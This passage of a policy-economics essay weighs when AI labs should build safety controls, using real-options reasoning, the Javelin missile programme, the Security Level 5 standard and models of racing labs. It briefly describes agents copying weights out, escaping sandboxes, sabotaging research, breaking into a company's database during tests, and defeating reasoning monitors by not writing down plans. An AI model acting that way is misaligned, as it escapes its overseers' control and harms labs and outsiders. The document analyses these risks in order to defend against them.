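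The modular version is cheaper on average than the ordinary one if the chance that the control becomes obsolete while the lab still needs it is above 29%. At a risk of 3% a month, the chance reaches that level after about 11 months. Over 24 months, the modular version costs an average of $13.6 million, compared with $15.2 million for the ordinary one. A lab that expects to need the control for only six months should build the ordinary version and save the extra $2 million upfront.

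This calculation assumes that the lab can replace the obsolete part separately. If that is true only half the time, and the lab otherwise has to rebuild everything for $10 million, the modular version is cheaper only when the chance of obsolescence is above 57%, a level it reaches after about 28 months.

Modular design works best when the protected system changes or a cheaper part appears, because engineers can often predict which part they will want to replace. It helps less when the threat changes. The military could modify SAGE's radars to look for missiles, but no replacement part would have let the network's fighters shoot them down.

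The Pentagon's experience is also a reason not to expect too much from modular design. Most of the weapons programmes GAO reviewed reported using it, as the law generally requires, but they were still slow. GAO found that it works best when combined with other practices, such as delivering a basic version first.

Making a control modular may also delay its first version. If the extra design work adds two months to a control that the lab already needs, and halted work costs $10 million a month as before, the delay costs $20 million. That is far more than the lab could save on a later rebuild, so it should build the simpler version first.

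## Paying in stages to keep a control available

A lab that builds a control too early may waste money if the control goes out of date before it is needed, but a lab that starts too late is left unprotected. Paying in stages can reduce both risks. The lab pays now for the slow or cheap parts, such as a design, a place in a supplier's queue or a few trained staff, and decides on the rest when it knows more. The first payment buys a real option, because the lab can then finish the control quickly but doesn't have to.

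Paying early makes sense only if the lab couldn't catch up later. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) attributes the need for a first payment to path dependence, meaning that what a firm can do next depends on what it has already done. A lab can move its riskiest research into a shielded building next spring only if the building exists by then. But it can block a network route in an afternoon with no preparation, so it has no reason to pay in advance for that option.

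### What the first payment is worth

In the two-date example, a control costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of averting a $30 million loss. Building now is worth $5 million, and waiting is worth $0.

Suppose the lab can instead pay 2 now for the slow parts and 8 later, and that this preparation cuts the loss in the unprotected period from 20 to 4. If the capability doesn't arrive, the lab never pays the 8. Staging is then worth

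$$0.5 \times (30 - 4 - 8) - 2 = 7,$$

which beats both alternatives.

To get a general rule, let K₁ be the first payment and K₂ the second, adding up to K, and let D′ be the loss in the shortened unprotected period. Staging is worth p(H − D′ − K₂) − K₁, and waiting is worth p(H − D − K). Subtracting one from the other shows that staging is better than waiting if

$$p\,(D - D') > (1-p)\,K_1.$$

This is the earlier rule for building now, applied to the first payment alone. The lab risks only K₁, and it gains the part of the loss that preparation avoids. In the example, it risks 1 to gain 8, so staging is better than waiting whenever the chance of arrival is above 11%.

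The same subtraction shows that staging is better than building now if (1 − p)K₂ > pD′, which is true up to a 67% chance of arrival. Above that, the lab should build the whole control now.

| Chance of arrival | Build now | Pay in stages | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 30% | −1 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 80% | 14 | 12.4 | 0 |

The best first purchases are those that remove the most months of delay per dollar. The 18-month hardware project described earlier includes three months of design and ten months of waiting for equipment. If the design costs $1 million and a $0.5 million deposit cuts the wait to two months, the lab removes 11 months for $1.5 million. If halted work costs $10 million a month, that is worth doing even with a 2% chance of needing the control.

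Splitting a project usually raises its total cost, because prices change and returning engineers have to relearn the design. In the example, the second payment could rise from 8 to 12 before building everything at once became equally good. Upkeep is a bigger worry if the wait is long, because the lab has to keep paying its trained staff and updating the design.

Staging works badly when the slow parts of a control are the expensive ones. If the lab has to pay 8 now and 2 later, staging is worth 4, less than building the whole control now would be worth.

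### Several designs before one choice

Economists at RAND made a similar argument about weapons in the 1950s, before the term "real option" was in use. A 1954 paper by Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The choice between unique and diverse actions in weapons acquisition*, compared committing to a single best design with pursuing several and choosing later. Pursuing several costs more at first but commits the buyer for less time. Alchian and Kessel were "obstinately insistent" that this kind of insurance was right for research and development, but kept an open mind about procurement.

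According to *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), parallel development is worthwhile when the technical advance is large, the best approach is unclear, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. RAND's abstract adds that early work has to reduce the uncertainty substantially. It may sometimes be worth fully developing and testing several systems, then ordering only one.

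In simple cases, a lab can calculate how many designs to prototype. Suppose each prototype of a new monitor costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of working, and the lab will lose $60 million in halted work if none works. A second prototype cuts the chance of total failure from 50% to 25%, which saves $15 million on average. The fifth saves $1.9 million, but a sixth would save only $0.9 million, less than it costs, so the lab should stop at five. This assumes that the prototypes fail independently. Five monitors that all read an agent's written reasoning would probably fail together if the agent stopped writing down its plans.

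### The Javelin missile

The US Army followed this approach in the 1980s, when it needed a portable anti-tank missile to replace the Dragon, which was unreliable and hard to aim. The new missile became the Javelin. *Real Options in Military System Acquisition* (Angelis, Ford and Dillard, 2013), a Naval Postgraduate School study, valued the Army's decision as a set of real options. Dillard had been an assistant project manager on the missile.

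In August 1986, the Army gave three teams $30 million each to develop competing guidance systems:

- **Laser.** The gunner kept a laser beam on the target while the missile followed it, and so stayed exposed to enemy fire. This was the cheapest system, at an estimated $90,000 per kill.
- **Fibre-optic.** A camera in the missile's nose sent pictures back along a thin fibre, and the gunner steered with a joystick from behind cover. It needed the most training and cost an estimated $110,000 per kill.
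- **Infrared.** The missile locked on to a heat image of the target and flew there by itself, so the gunner could hide as soon as it was launched. The Army considered it the riskiest technology and the most expensive, at $150,000 per kill.

After 27 months, each team had flown more than a dozen missiles and hit the target over 60% of the time.

Angelis and colleagues scored each system on lethality, tactical advantage, the gunner's safety and ease of procurement. They then compared buying it with and without an option. Without one, the Army commits to a technology and pays extra to fix it if development fails, whereas an option lets the Army abandon the failed technology and pay nothing more. The option's value is the difference in expected cost between the two.

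| In millions of dollars, except the first two rows | Laser | Fibre-optic | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness score, out of 10 | 5.69 | 5.88 | 6.79 |
| Chance that development succeeds | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Programme cost for 2,000 missiles | 180 | 220 | 300 |
| Extra cost to fix a failure | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Expected cost without the option | 200 | 255 | 354 |
| Expected cost with the option | 108 | 110 | 120 |
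| Value of the option | 92 | 145 | 234 |

The laser system was the best value after allowing for the chance of failure. Angelis and colleagues reasoned that the Army should pay no more for all three options combined than its preferred option was worth, which was $92 million. The Army paid $90 million. Angelis and colleagues would have divided the $92 million by risk, with about $25 million for the laser team, $30 million for the fibre-optic team and $37 million for the infrared team.

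The close match between $90 million and $92 million is less impressive than it looks. The scores and the chances of success are notional, and the method has a serious flaw. If q is the chance of success, C the programme cost and X the cost of fixing a failure, the option's value simplifies to

$$[\,C + (1-q)X\,] - qC = (1-q)(C+X).$$

The option is therefore worth more the likelier the technology is to fail. If the infrared system were certain to fail, its option would be worth $390 million, the maximum, because the method assigns no cost to ending up without a missile. If having no missile costs the Army N, the value drops to (1 − q)(C + X − N). With an invented N of $150 million, the laser option is worth $32 million, barely more than one of the three contracts.

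The method also leaves out the main benefit of funding three teams, that one may succeed where the others fail. If the teams' outcomes are independent, the study's estimates imply an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 60% for the laser team alone. So these numbers don't show whether the options were worth more or less than the study's figure.

The Army's later experience is more useful to a lab than the valuation. The Army's cost analysis also favoured the laser, but its selection board chose infrared because gunners were more likely to survive. Full-scale development began in June 1989, with a key sensor still around level 5 on the nine-level readiness scale. About 18 months later, the project ran into trouble with the sensor, the missile's weight and the tracking software. The development phase grew from 36 to 54 months, and its cost rose from $298 million to $443 million.

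The missile turned out very well: soldiers have fired more than 1,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan, with close to 98% reliability. But all three teams had passed their trials, so spending the $90 million did not reveal the problems that later added a year and a half to the schedule. A lab that pays for a pilot should ask which remaining risks the pilot can expose, because a monitor that works on 50 agents in a test cluster may still fail on 10,000.

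### Security Level 5

The closest case in AI is the attempt to make Security Level 5 (SL5) available before labs need it. SL5 is the highest level defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, has drafted a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes the state attackers that SL5 is meant to stop as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and can use a state's infrastructure.

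The first version, dated March 2026, covers only requirements with long lead times, since a lab can't add those at short notice. Its 43 controls build on an existing US government catalogue. Most of the other controls that SL5 needs will come in later versions.

Everything with access to the protected models sits in rooms built to the rules for handling US intelligence secrets. The rooms have no windows if safety codes allow it, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind someone else.

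The SL5 network is cut off from outside networks. Within it, the model weights stay in smaller enclaves, each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second (an invented figure), copying them out would take about 230 days, even if no alarm went off. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the lab needs to send out.

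AI chips have to protect the model's weights even if an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into. Chip makers must build in this protection before they finalise a chip's design, so a lab has to ask for it years ahead.

Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level can enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they can't enter alone.

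The remaining controls mostly concern suppliers and the screening of outside data, which could carry hidden attacks on the models.

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. An undated page from the Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a target of three to six months for activation. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether suitable chips will exist in time.

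In the terms of the two-date rule, the task force is trying to shrink D. RAND's summary of its 2024 study suggested that the critical measures against top state attackers might take about five years to put in place. At $10 million a month, halting work for five years would cost $600 million, and halting it for six months $60 million. A first stage with a sunk cost of $100 million would then be worth paying for if the lab thought it had more than a 16% chance of needing SL5. In practice, rather than stop for five years, a lab would carry on with weaker protection, which is the outcome the task force wants to avoid.

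But a lab can't activate a building or chips in six months unless the building and the chips have already been made. A lab that wants the full six-month option may therefore have to pay for most of SL5 first, and the earlier example with 8 now and 2 later suggests that it might as well build all of SL5 now. A cheaper option would cover designs, a site, agreements with chip makers and a small pilot. That would shorten the lead time considerably, but probably not to six months.

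### How long it would take, and who would pay

In 2024, RAND thought labs could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, within about a year. It described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected labs to need help from the national security community to reach it. It generally advised labs to finish one security level before investing in the next, but a lab that needs several levels within a few years should start the slow parts of the higher ones in parallel.

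The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, paying in stages to keep SL5 available would preserve a control that doesn't work against those states.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It proposes SL5 facilities that a developer could build now with proven technology, and recommends detailed design and prototyping. These facilities would only run finished models, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they suit national security work better than a lab's daily research. This is progress since 2024, but running models is easier to secure than training them, which needs far more computers and constantly changing code.

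*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government fund a national effort over two to three years so that this level of security is available if needed. The effort would cover software, hardware, staff, facilities and shared services such as tests by government hackers. Work on the facilities would proceed in stages, starting with a feasibility study, then small pilots that run models but don't train them, and finally full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, the pilots could also house a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.

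This staging is better than starting with full-scale construction, because the pilots are useful even if the government stops there. Nevo also argues that having the tools ready does not in itself slow AI progress. If the government pays, the expense doesn't slow progress, but a lab's best security engineers can't prepare for SL5 and fix this month's gaps at the same time.

Work on the first stage has started. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the task force is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs and plans to produce a revised standard and guidance on implementing it.

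SL5 may arrive late. Thiergart and colleagues name a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for it. Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, almost 14 months before the start of 2028, that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up research. Full automation is a higher bar, so labs may still have time. But the task force considered it likely, according to its page, that labs would automate AI research before reaching SL5 if nothing changed.

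### Thieves and agents

RAND's 2024 study is about people stealing model weights, but much of what stops a thief would also stop an agent. An agent trying to copy itself out of an enclave would face the same limit on outgoing data, and one that broke out of its sandbox would find no internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect the defences to overlap substantially, but the first version of their work includes no measures specifically for misaligned models.

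The overlap ends where the agent has legitimate access. Under the standard, AI-run experiments take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges, using code that hasn't passed full human review. An agent there could sabotage research without sending anything out of the building. The standard also does little to secure the agents that employees use every day, because those agents need the internet.

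In a 2025 talk, Thiergart (*Security*) said that nobody could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but that containment could give people time to find better solutions. That is a reasonable case for SL5, as long as the lab uses the time to look for them.

Labs have promised less than SL5. Nevo notes that Google DeepMind's 2025 policy called for only Level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo reads OpenAI's 2025 policy as committing to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 for the industry, which is also below SL5. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard, although, according to its acknowledgements, being listed does not imply endorsement.

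### How staging can go wrong

The option to finish a control later is worthless if the lab doesn't use it. When the capability arrives, the lab must make the second payment and accept slower research, just when it has a valuable new model to work on. Suppose there is a one in four chance that it refuses and goes unprotected. Staging in the two-date example is then worth 4.75 instead of 7, slightly less than building now. Doubt about whether the lab will follow through is therefore a reason to build more of the control at the start.

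The lab can make refusal less likely by setting aside the money and naming the person who decides. Angelis and colleagues point out that an option needs a signal to watch and a rule for acting on it. Anthropic did switch on its ASL-3 protections, which is an encouraging precedent, but they affected few users, while activating SL5 would disrupt almost everyone at a lab.

A lab may also mistake preparation for protection. A finished design doesn't stop attackers, but managers who have paid for one may feel safer and run riskier models. The calculation also depends on how much time the preparation saves. If the first payment of 2 saves no time, so that the unprotected loss is still 20, staging is worth −1, and the lab would have done better to wait. A lab can check the time saved by rehearsing. If moving one research team into the secure network takes five months, the six-month target for the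 whole company is wrong.

*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) raises a deeper objection, that investing in stages does not by itself create an option. An option has value because the holder can drop it, and dropping it is easy only when everyone knows in advance what counts as failure. In exploratory work, the team keeps finding new things to try, so the project never clearly fails and nobody ends it. For example, a team whose monitor can't catch deceptive agents may find that it catches careless ones, and ask for another year.

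In the two-date example, staging is worth only 3 if the lab always pays the remaining 8, even when the capability hasn't arrived. Staging beats building now only if the lab would stop in more than half of the cases where it should.

*Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) counters that escalation of commitment is mainly a problem outside the unregulated for-profit sector. The GPS ground system that the Pentagon kept funding for more than 13 years fits that pattern. Still, *Real Options Meet Organizational Theory* (2007) finds reason for concern in any organisation that runs a new project inside its existing operations, because routines and culture grow around the project and make it harder to abandon.

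Strict rules for stopping would help, but Adner and Levinthal argue in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that an organisation that drops projects efficiently will also discard some useful discoveries. They also distinguish exploratory work from an investment that opens up next steps known in advance.

That distinction divides a lab's controls fairly well. A secure cluster has a known next step at each stage, so before the first payment the lab can write down what would make it stop, such as two new models in a row that show no sign of the dangerous ability. Research on detecting deception has no such known steps. The lab should fund it as research, with a budget it can afford to lose, and shouldn't count it as an option on a working control.

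## How competition between labs changes the choice

Outsiders bear part of the loss when a control is late, although the calculations so far have mostly treated the lab as bearing all of it. A lab that slows down to build a control may also lose customers to a rival. Both are reasons for a lab to build controls later than would be best for everyone together.

### Who pays when a control is late

In the two-date example, a lab that bears only 40% of the loss in the unprotected year waits, although building now would be better overall. It switches when its share passes one half. With the earlier symbols, the share at which a lab switches is

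$$\frac{(1-p)K}{pD}.$$

If the chance of arrival is two thirds instead of one half, a share of one quarter is enough.

This assumes that the lab bears the full $10 million loss that even a late control would avert. If it bears only 40% of that loss as well, it will never build the control, because it would pay $10 million to save itself $4 million.

A lab's share of the losses from a security failure includes halted work, harm to its reputation, and any legal damages or fines. Others bear the rest, such as the company whose database an agent broke into during Anthropic's tests, or the victims of someone using a stolen model. Rival labs may gain, because customers can switch to them when a lab stops work.

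That gain matters once a lab knows it is late. In the earlier invented example, unprotected work causes $30 million of expected harm a month and halting work costs $10 million. A lab that bears 40% of the harm will stop, because carrying on would cost it $12 million a month. But if stopping also sends $5 million a month of business to rivals, stopping costs the lab $15 million and it will carry on. The lab then loses $2 million a month more than if it could stop without losing business, while the total loss to everyone triples from $10 million to $30 million.

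Competition also leads a lab to choose a later readiness date. In the forecast with a median of 24 months, where each month early costs $1 million and each month late costs $9 million, the best date for everyone is 11.2 months from now. A lab that bears 40% of the cost of lateness would choose 16.2 months. If the control also slows its research enough to lose it $2 million a month to rivals, it would choose 22.9 months. If the control takes 18 months to build, that lab would start in about five months, although the best start date for everyone was almost seven months ago.

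### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

A lab might not wait even when it risks a catastrophe that would ruin the lab itself, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026). The paper, first posted in December 2025, describes a preemption game, in which two players each decide when to act and the first to act takes most of the prize. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the players Tan mainly has in mind are the United States and China.

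Let V be the value of AGI, K the leader's sunk cost, q the chance that the AGI is safe, and Z the cost to each player of a catastrophe if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

$$\text{leader} = qV - (1-q)Z - K, \qquad \text{follower} = -(1-q)Z.$$

The follower suffers the catastrophe even if it has deployed nothing, so the term with Z is in both payoffs. That term cancels when a player compares the two payoffs, and leading is better whenever qV exceeds K.

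As an invented example, suppose V is $100 billion, K is $10 billion, Z is $1,000 billion and q is 80%. The leader expects to lose $130 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each player would rather lead, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If Z were $10,000 billion, the expected losses would be $1,930 billion and $2,000 billion, and the gap would still be $70 billion.

A player therefore deploys once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment isn't worth the risk for the leader until V exceeds 262.5, or for the two players together until V exceeds 512.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region". This region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

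Waiting normally protects an investor from a mistake, but it doesn't protect the follower in Tan's model, because the leader's mistake ruins both. However, Tan doesn't calculate the value of waiting. The thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so they aren't affected by uncertainty about V, which is central to the standard theory.

The race gets worse if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a player thinks its rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe, the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170. That player would then race harder if the potential catastrophe were more harmful.

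A lab that deploys early may do so before its controls are ready. A lab that reasoned like Tan's players would exclude the worst outcomes from D, its expected loss from a late control, because it would expect a rival to cause them anyway.

### Whether the catastrophe really cancels

Tan acknowledges that one player may lose more from a catastrophe than the other. That alone wouldn't stop Z from cancelling, because each player compares only its own payoffs. The cancellation depends on a player losing the same amount whoever causes the catastrophe, as Tan's payoffs imply. This holds for human extinction, but not for much of the harm that containment controls prevent. The labs that halted training in 2026 did so mainly because of what their own agents had done. In the example, a player no longer gains by leading if it loses an extra 350 or more, about a third of the shared loss, when it causes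 the catastrophe.

The result also depends on the rival deploying if the player doesn't. If the player has real doubts about this, the size of the catastrophe does matter. Suppose both get nothing if neither deploys. Leading is then better only if the player thinks the rival is more than 65% likely to deploy, and this threshold rises to 96.5% if the catastrophe is ten times as bad.

Tan contrasts the result with a model from RAND, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because RAND's players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already in it.

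But restraint can also survive in a race that has started. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. What the firms do depends on how the effective risk of disaster compares with two boundaries:

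$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-g)\alpha.$$

Below the lower boundary, lasting restraint is impossible. Between the two boundaries, the firms may race or both slow down to match progress on safety. Above the upper boundary, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while. The prospect of a shared disaster can therefore deter even firms that care only about their own profits from racing permanently.

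At intermediate risk, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. This is a realistic problem, since frontier labs use models internally before releasing them.

### More labs, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. The model also assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains.

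The main result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which makes AGI more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, which resembles Tan's, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

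Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, though, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

The assumption of limited resources fits large controls well. Anthropic's security push in 2026, for example, meant pausing most new features. But the assumption fits poorly for small controls such as making passwords expire sooner, which takes almost nothing away from research.

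In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much labs rush because they are competing for the prize and how much because each ignores the risk it imposes on others. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the labs take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

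Removing the contest first closes about 91% of that gap in risk, but removing it after the other force closes only 39%, because the two forces reinforce each other. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, and Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the figures are not a forecast.

Gan's model also suggests that labs would offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs in the model speed up, it falls only to 66%.

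### When a control pays for itself

A lab may have selfish reasons to build controls early, since good security can let a company use more AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models an ordinary firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but the firm gives it broader access to data and systems, so a breach does more damage.

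Let θ be the AI's capability, μ how well the firm is organised to use it, and λ how severe a breach would be, which depends partly on how well the firm limits what a compromised system can reach. If the risk is large enough to justify any spending on defence, the best amount of deployment is

$$\theta + \mu + 1 - 2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}.$$

A firm with no breach risk would deploy 4 units when θ and μ are both 2. It would deploy only 1 if λ were also 2, Choi's figure for healthcare. Better containment that cut λ to 1.14 would raise deployment to 1.98 and profit from 0.50 to 1.96, so it would be worth up to 1.46 to the firm even if the firm cared nothing about outsiders.

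When containment is weak, firms can end up deploying less AI as it becomes more capable. If λ stays at 2, raising capability from 0.5 to 2 cuts deployment from 1.5 units to 1. Deployment falls only if greater capability brings broader access, breaches are costly enough (λ above 1), and capability is still below λ. A firm that gives each agent only the access its task requires can keep potential damage from growing with capability. Choi scaled λ from average breach costs in each industry, so the numbers are illustrative.

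Choi's argument is about firms other than frontier labs, but it partly applies to labs too. In August 2026, many of OpenAI's jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them into stronger isolation, so having that isolation ready earlier would have saved research time. Labs also sell to firms like the ones Choi discusses, which could use agents more widely if the agents came with good controls.

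The argument has two weaknesses. Choi notes that pressure from rivals may push a firm to adopt the most capable AI even when its security makes this unprofitable. A firm also ignores losses to outsiders. In Choi's financial services example, outsiders lose as much as the firm does. The firm deploys 1.84 units, but a regulator that controlled only deployment would allow 0.26.

### Which controls competition discourages most

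None of these papers ranks a lab's controls, so the table is an inference from them. The inference is based on the assumption that a lab puts off a control longer if the control delays releases or slows researchers, and if most of the benefit goes to others.

| Control | How much competition discourages it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a release until controls are ready | Most | Rivals can take the customers |
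| Secure research network that slows daily work | A lot | Every experiment takes longer |
| Monitoring that takes a fifth of computing power | Somewhat | It competes with research for computers, but helps the lab avoid halting work |
| Narrow permissions and an emergency stop | Little | They cost little and rarely slow anyone |
| Theft protection that staff hardly notice | Least | A theft could hand the lab's lead to a rival |

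Security Level 5 belongs in two of these rows. A lab has a selfish reason to build it, since it protects the lab's most valuable asset, but it would slow almost everyone's work. Competition probably leads a lab to adopt every protection for its weights that doesn't inconvenience researchers and to postpone the rest.

### What would make labs build sooner

In the readiness-date example, liability raises the lab's cost of being late. A rule that slows every lab equally removes the $2 million a month that the lab would otherwise lose to rivals.

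| Remedy | Lab's cost per month early | Lab's cost per month late | Lab's best readiness date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $3.6 million | 22.9 months from now |
| Liability for all harm | $3 million | $9 million | 17.3 months from now |
| Rule that slows every lab equally | $1 million | $3.6 million | 16.2 months from now |
| Both | $1 million | $9 million | 11.2 months from now |

In Tan's race, a liability penalty that falls only on the player that deploys doesn't cancel out. To make that player wait until deployment is worthwhile for both, the penalty has to be 2Z, because a catastrophe would cost each of them Z. That is $2 trillion in the example, and after the worst catastrophes no court would be left to collect it. Tan therefore suggests that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm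 follows. The 2Z penalty is charged only if the AGI proves unsafe. If forfeiture is certain, $400 billion would be enough in the example, but that is still far too much for a lab. Smaller sums would help in proportion, and a certificate that required working controls would give the lab a reason to start on those that take longest to build well before release.

Tan also considers guaranteeing the follower part of the winnings, so that a lab would lose less by falling behind while it builds a control. In the example, the follower's share would have to be about 49%, and a leading lab seems unlikely to agree to that.

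*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares several remedies for early release in a preliminary model of two firms, where the first to release gets 70% of the market. Without rules, the firms release at 0.38, in arbitrary units of time, but the best release date for society is 2.64. A tax on expected harm delays release to 0.78, credible voluntary commitments delay it to 2.40, and a minimum standard delays it to 2.64.

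A compulsory wait between submitting a model and releasing it makes things worse if labs must stop improving the model during the wait, because they submit earlier to keep their place. They might even submit a model with half-finished controls. A standard that required working controls would avoid this, and no lab would fall behind its competitors by complying.

Qi assumes models become safer as they improve, which is doubtful when the danger is an agent's abilities, so the dates mean little. Qi's reasons for preferring a standard to a waiting period are more convincing. But regulators have to be able to define the standard, and Qi points out that the European Union's technical standards for AI have repeatedly been late.

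Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach. But Gan finds that, with three labs and baseline figures, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one lab and match only part of a large one. A promise to build a control early is therefore worth more if every lab makes it and outsiders can check whether they keep it.

Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The voluntary accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. The audits could still lead labs to build some controls earlier, because a lab that expects an auditor to find a missing control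 has more to lose by building it late. But the audits don't reduce what a lab gains by being first, so they will probably help least with the controls that slow research.
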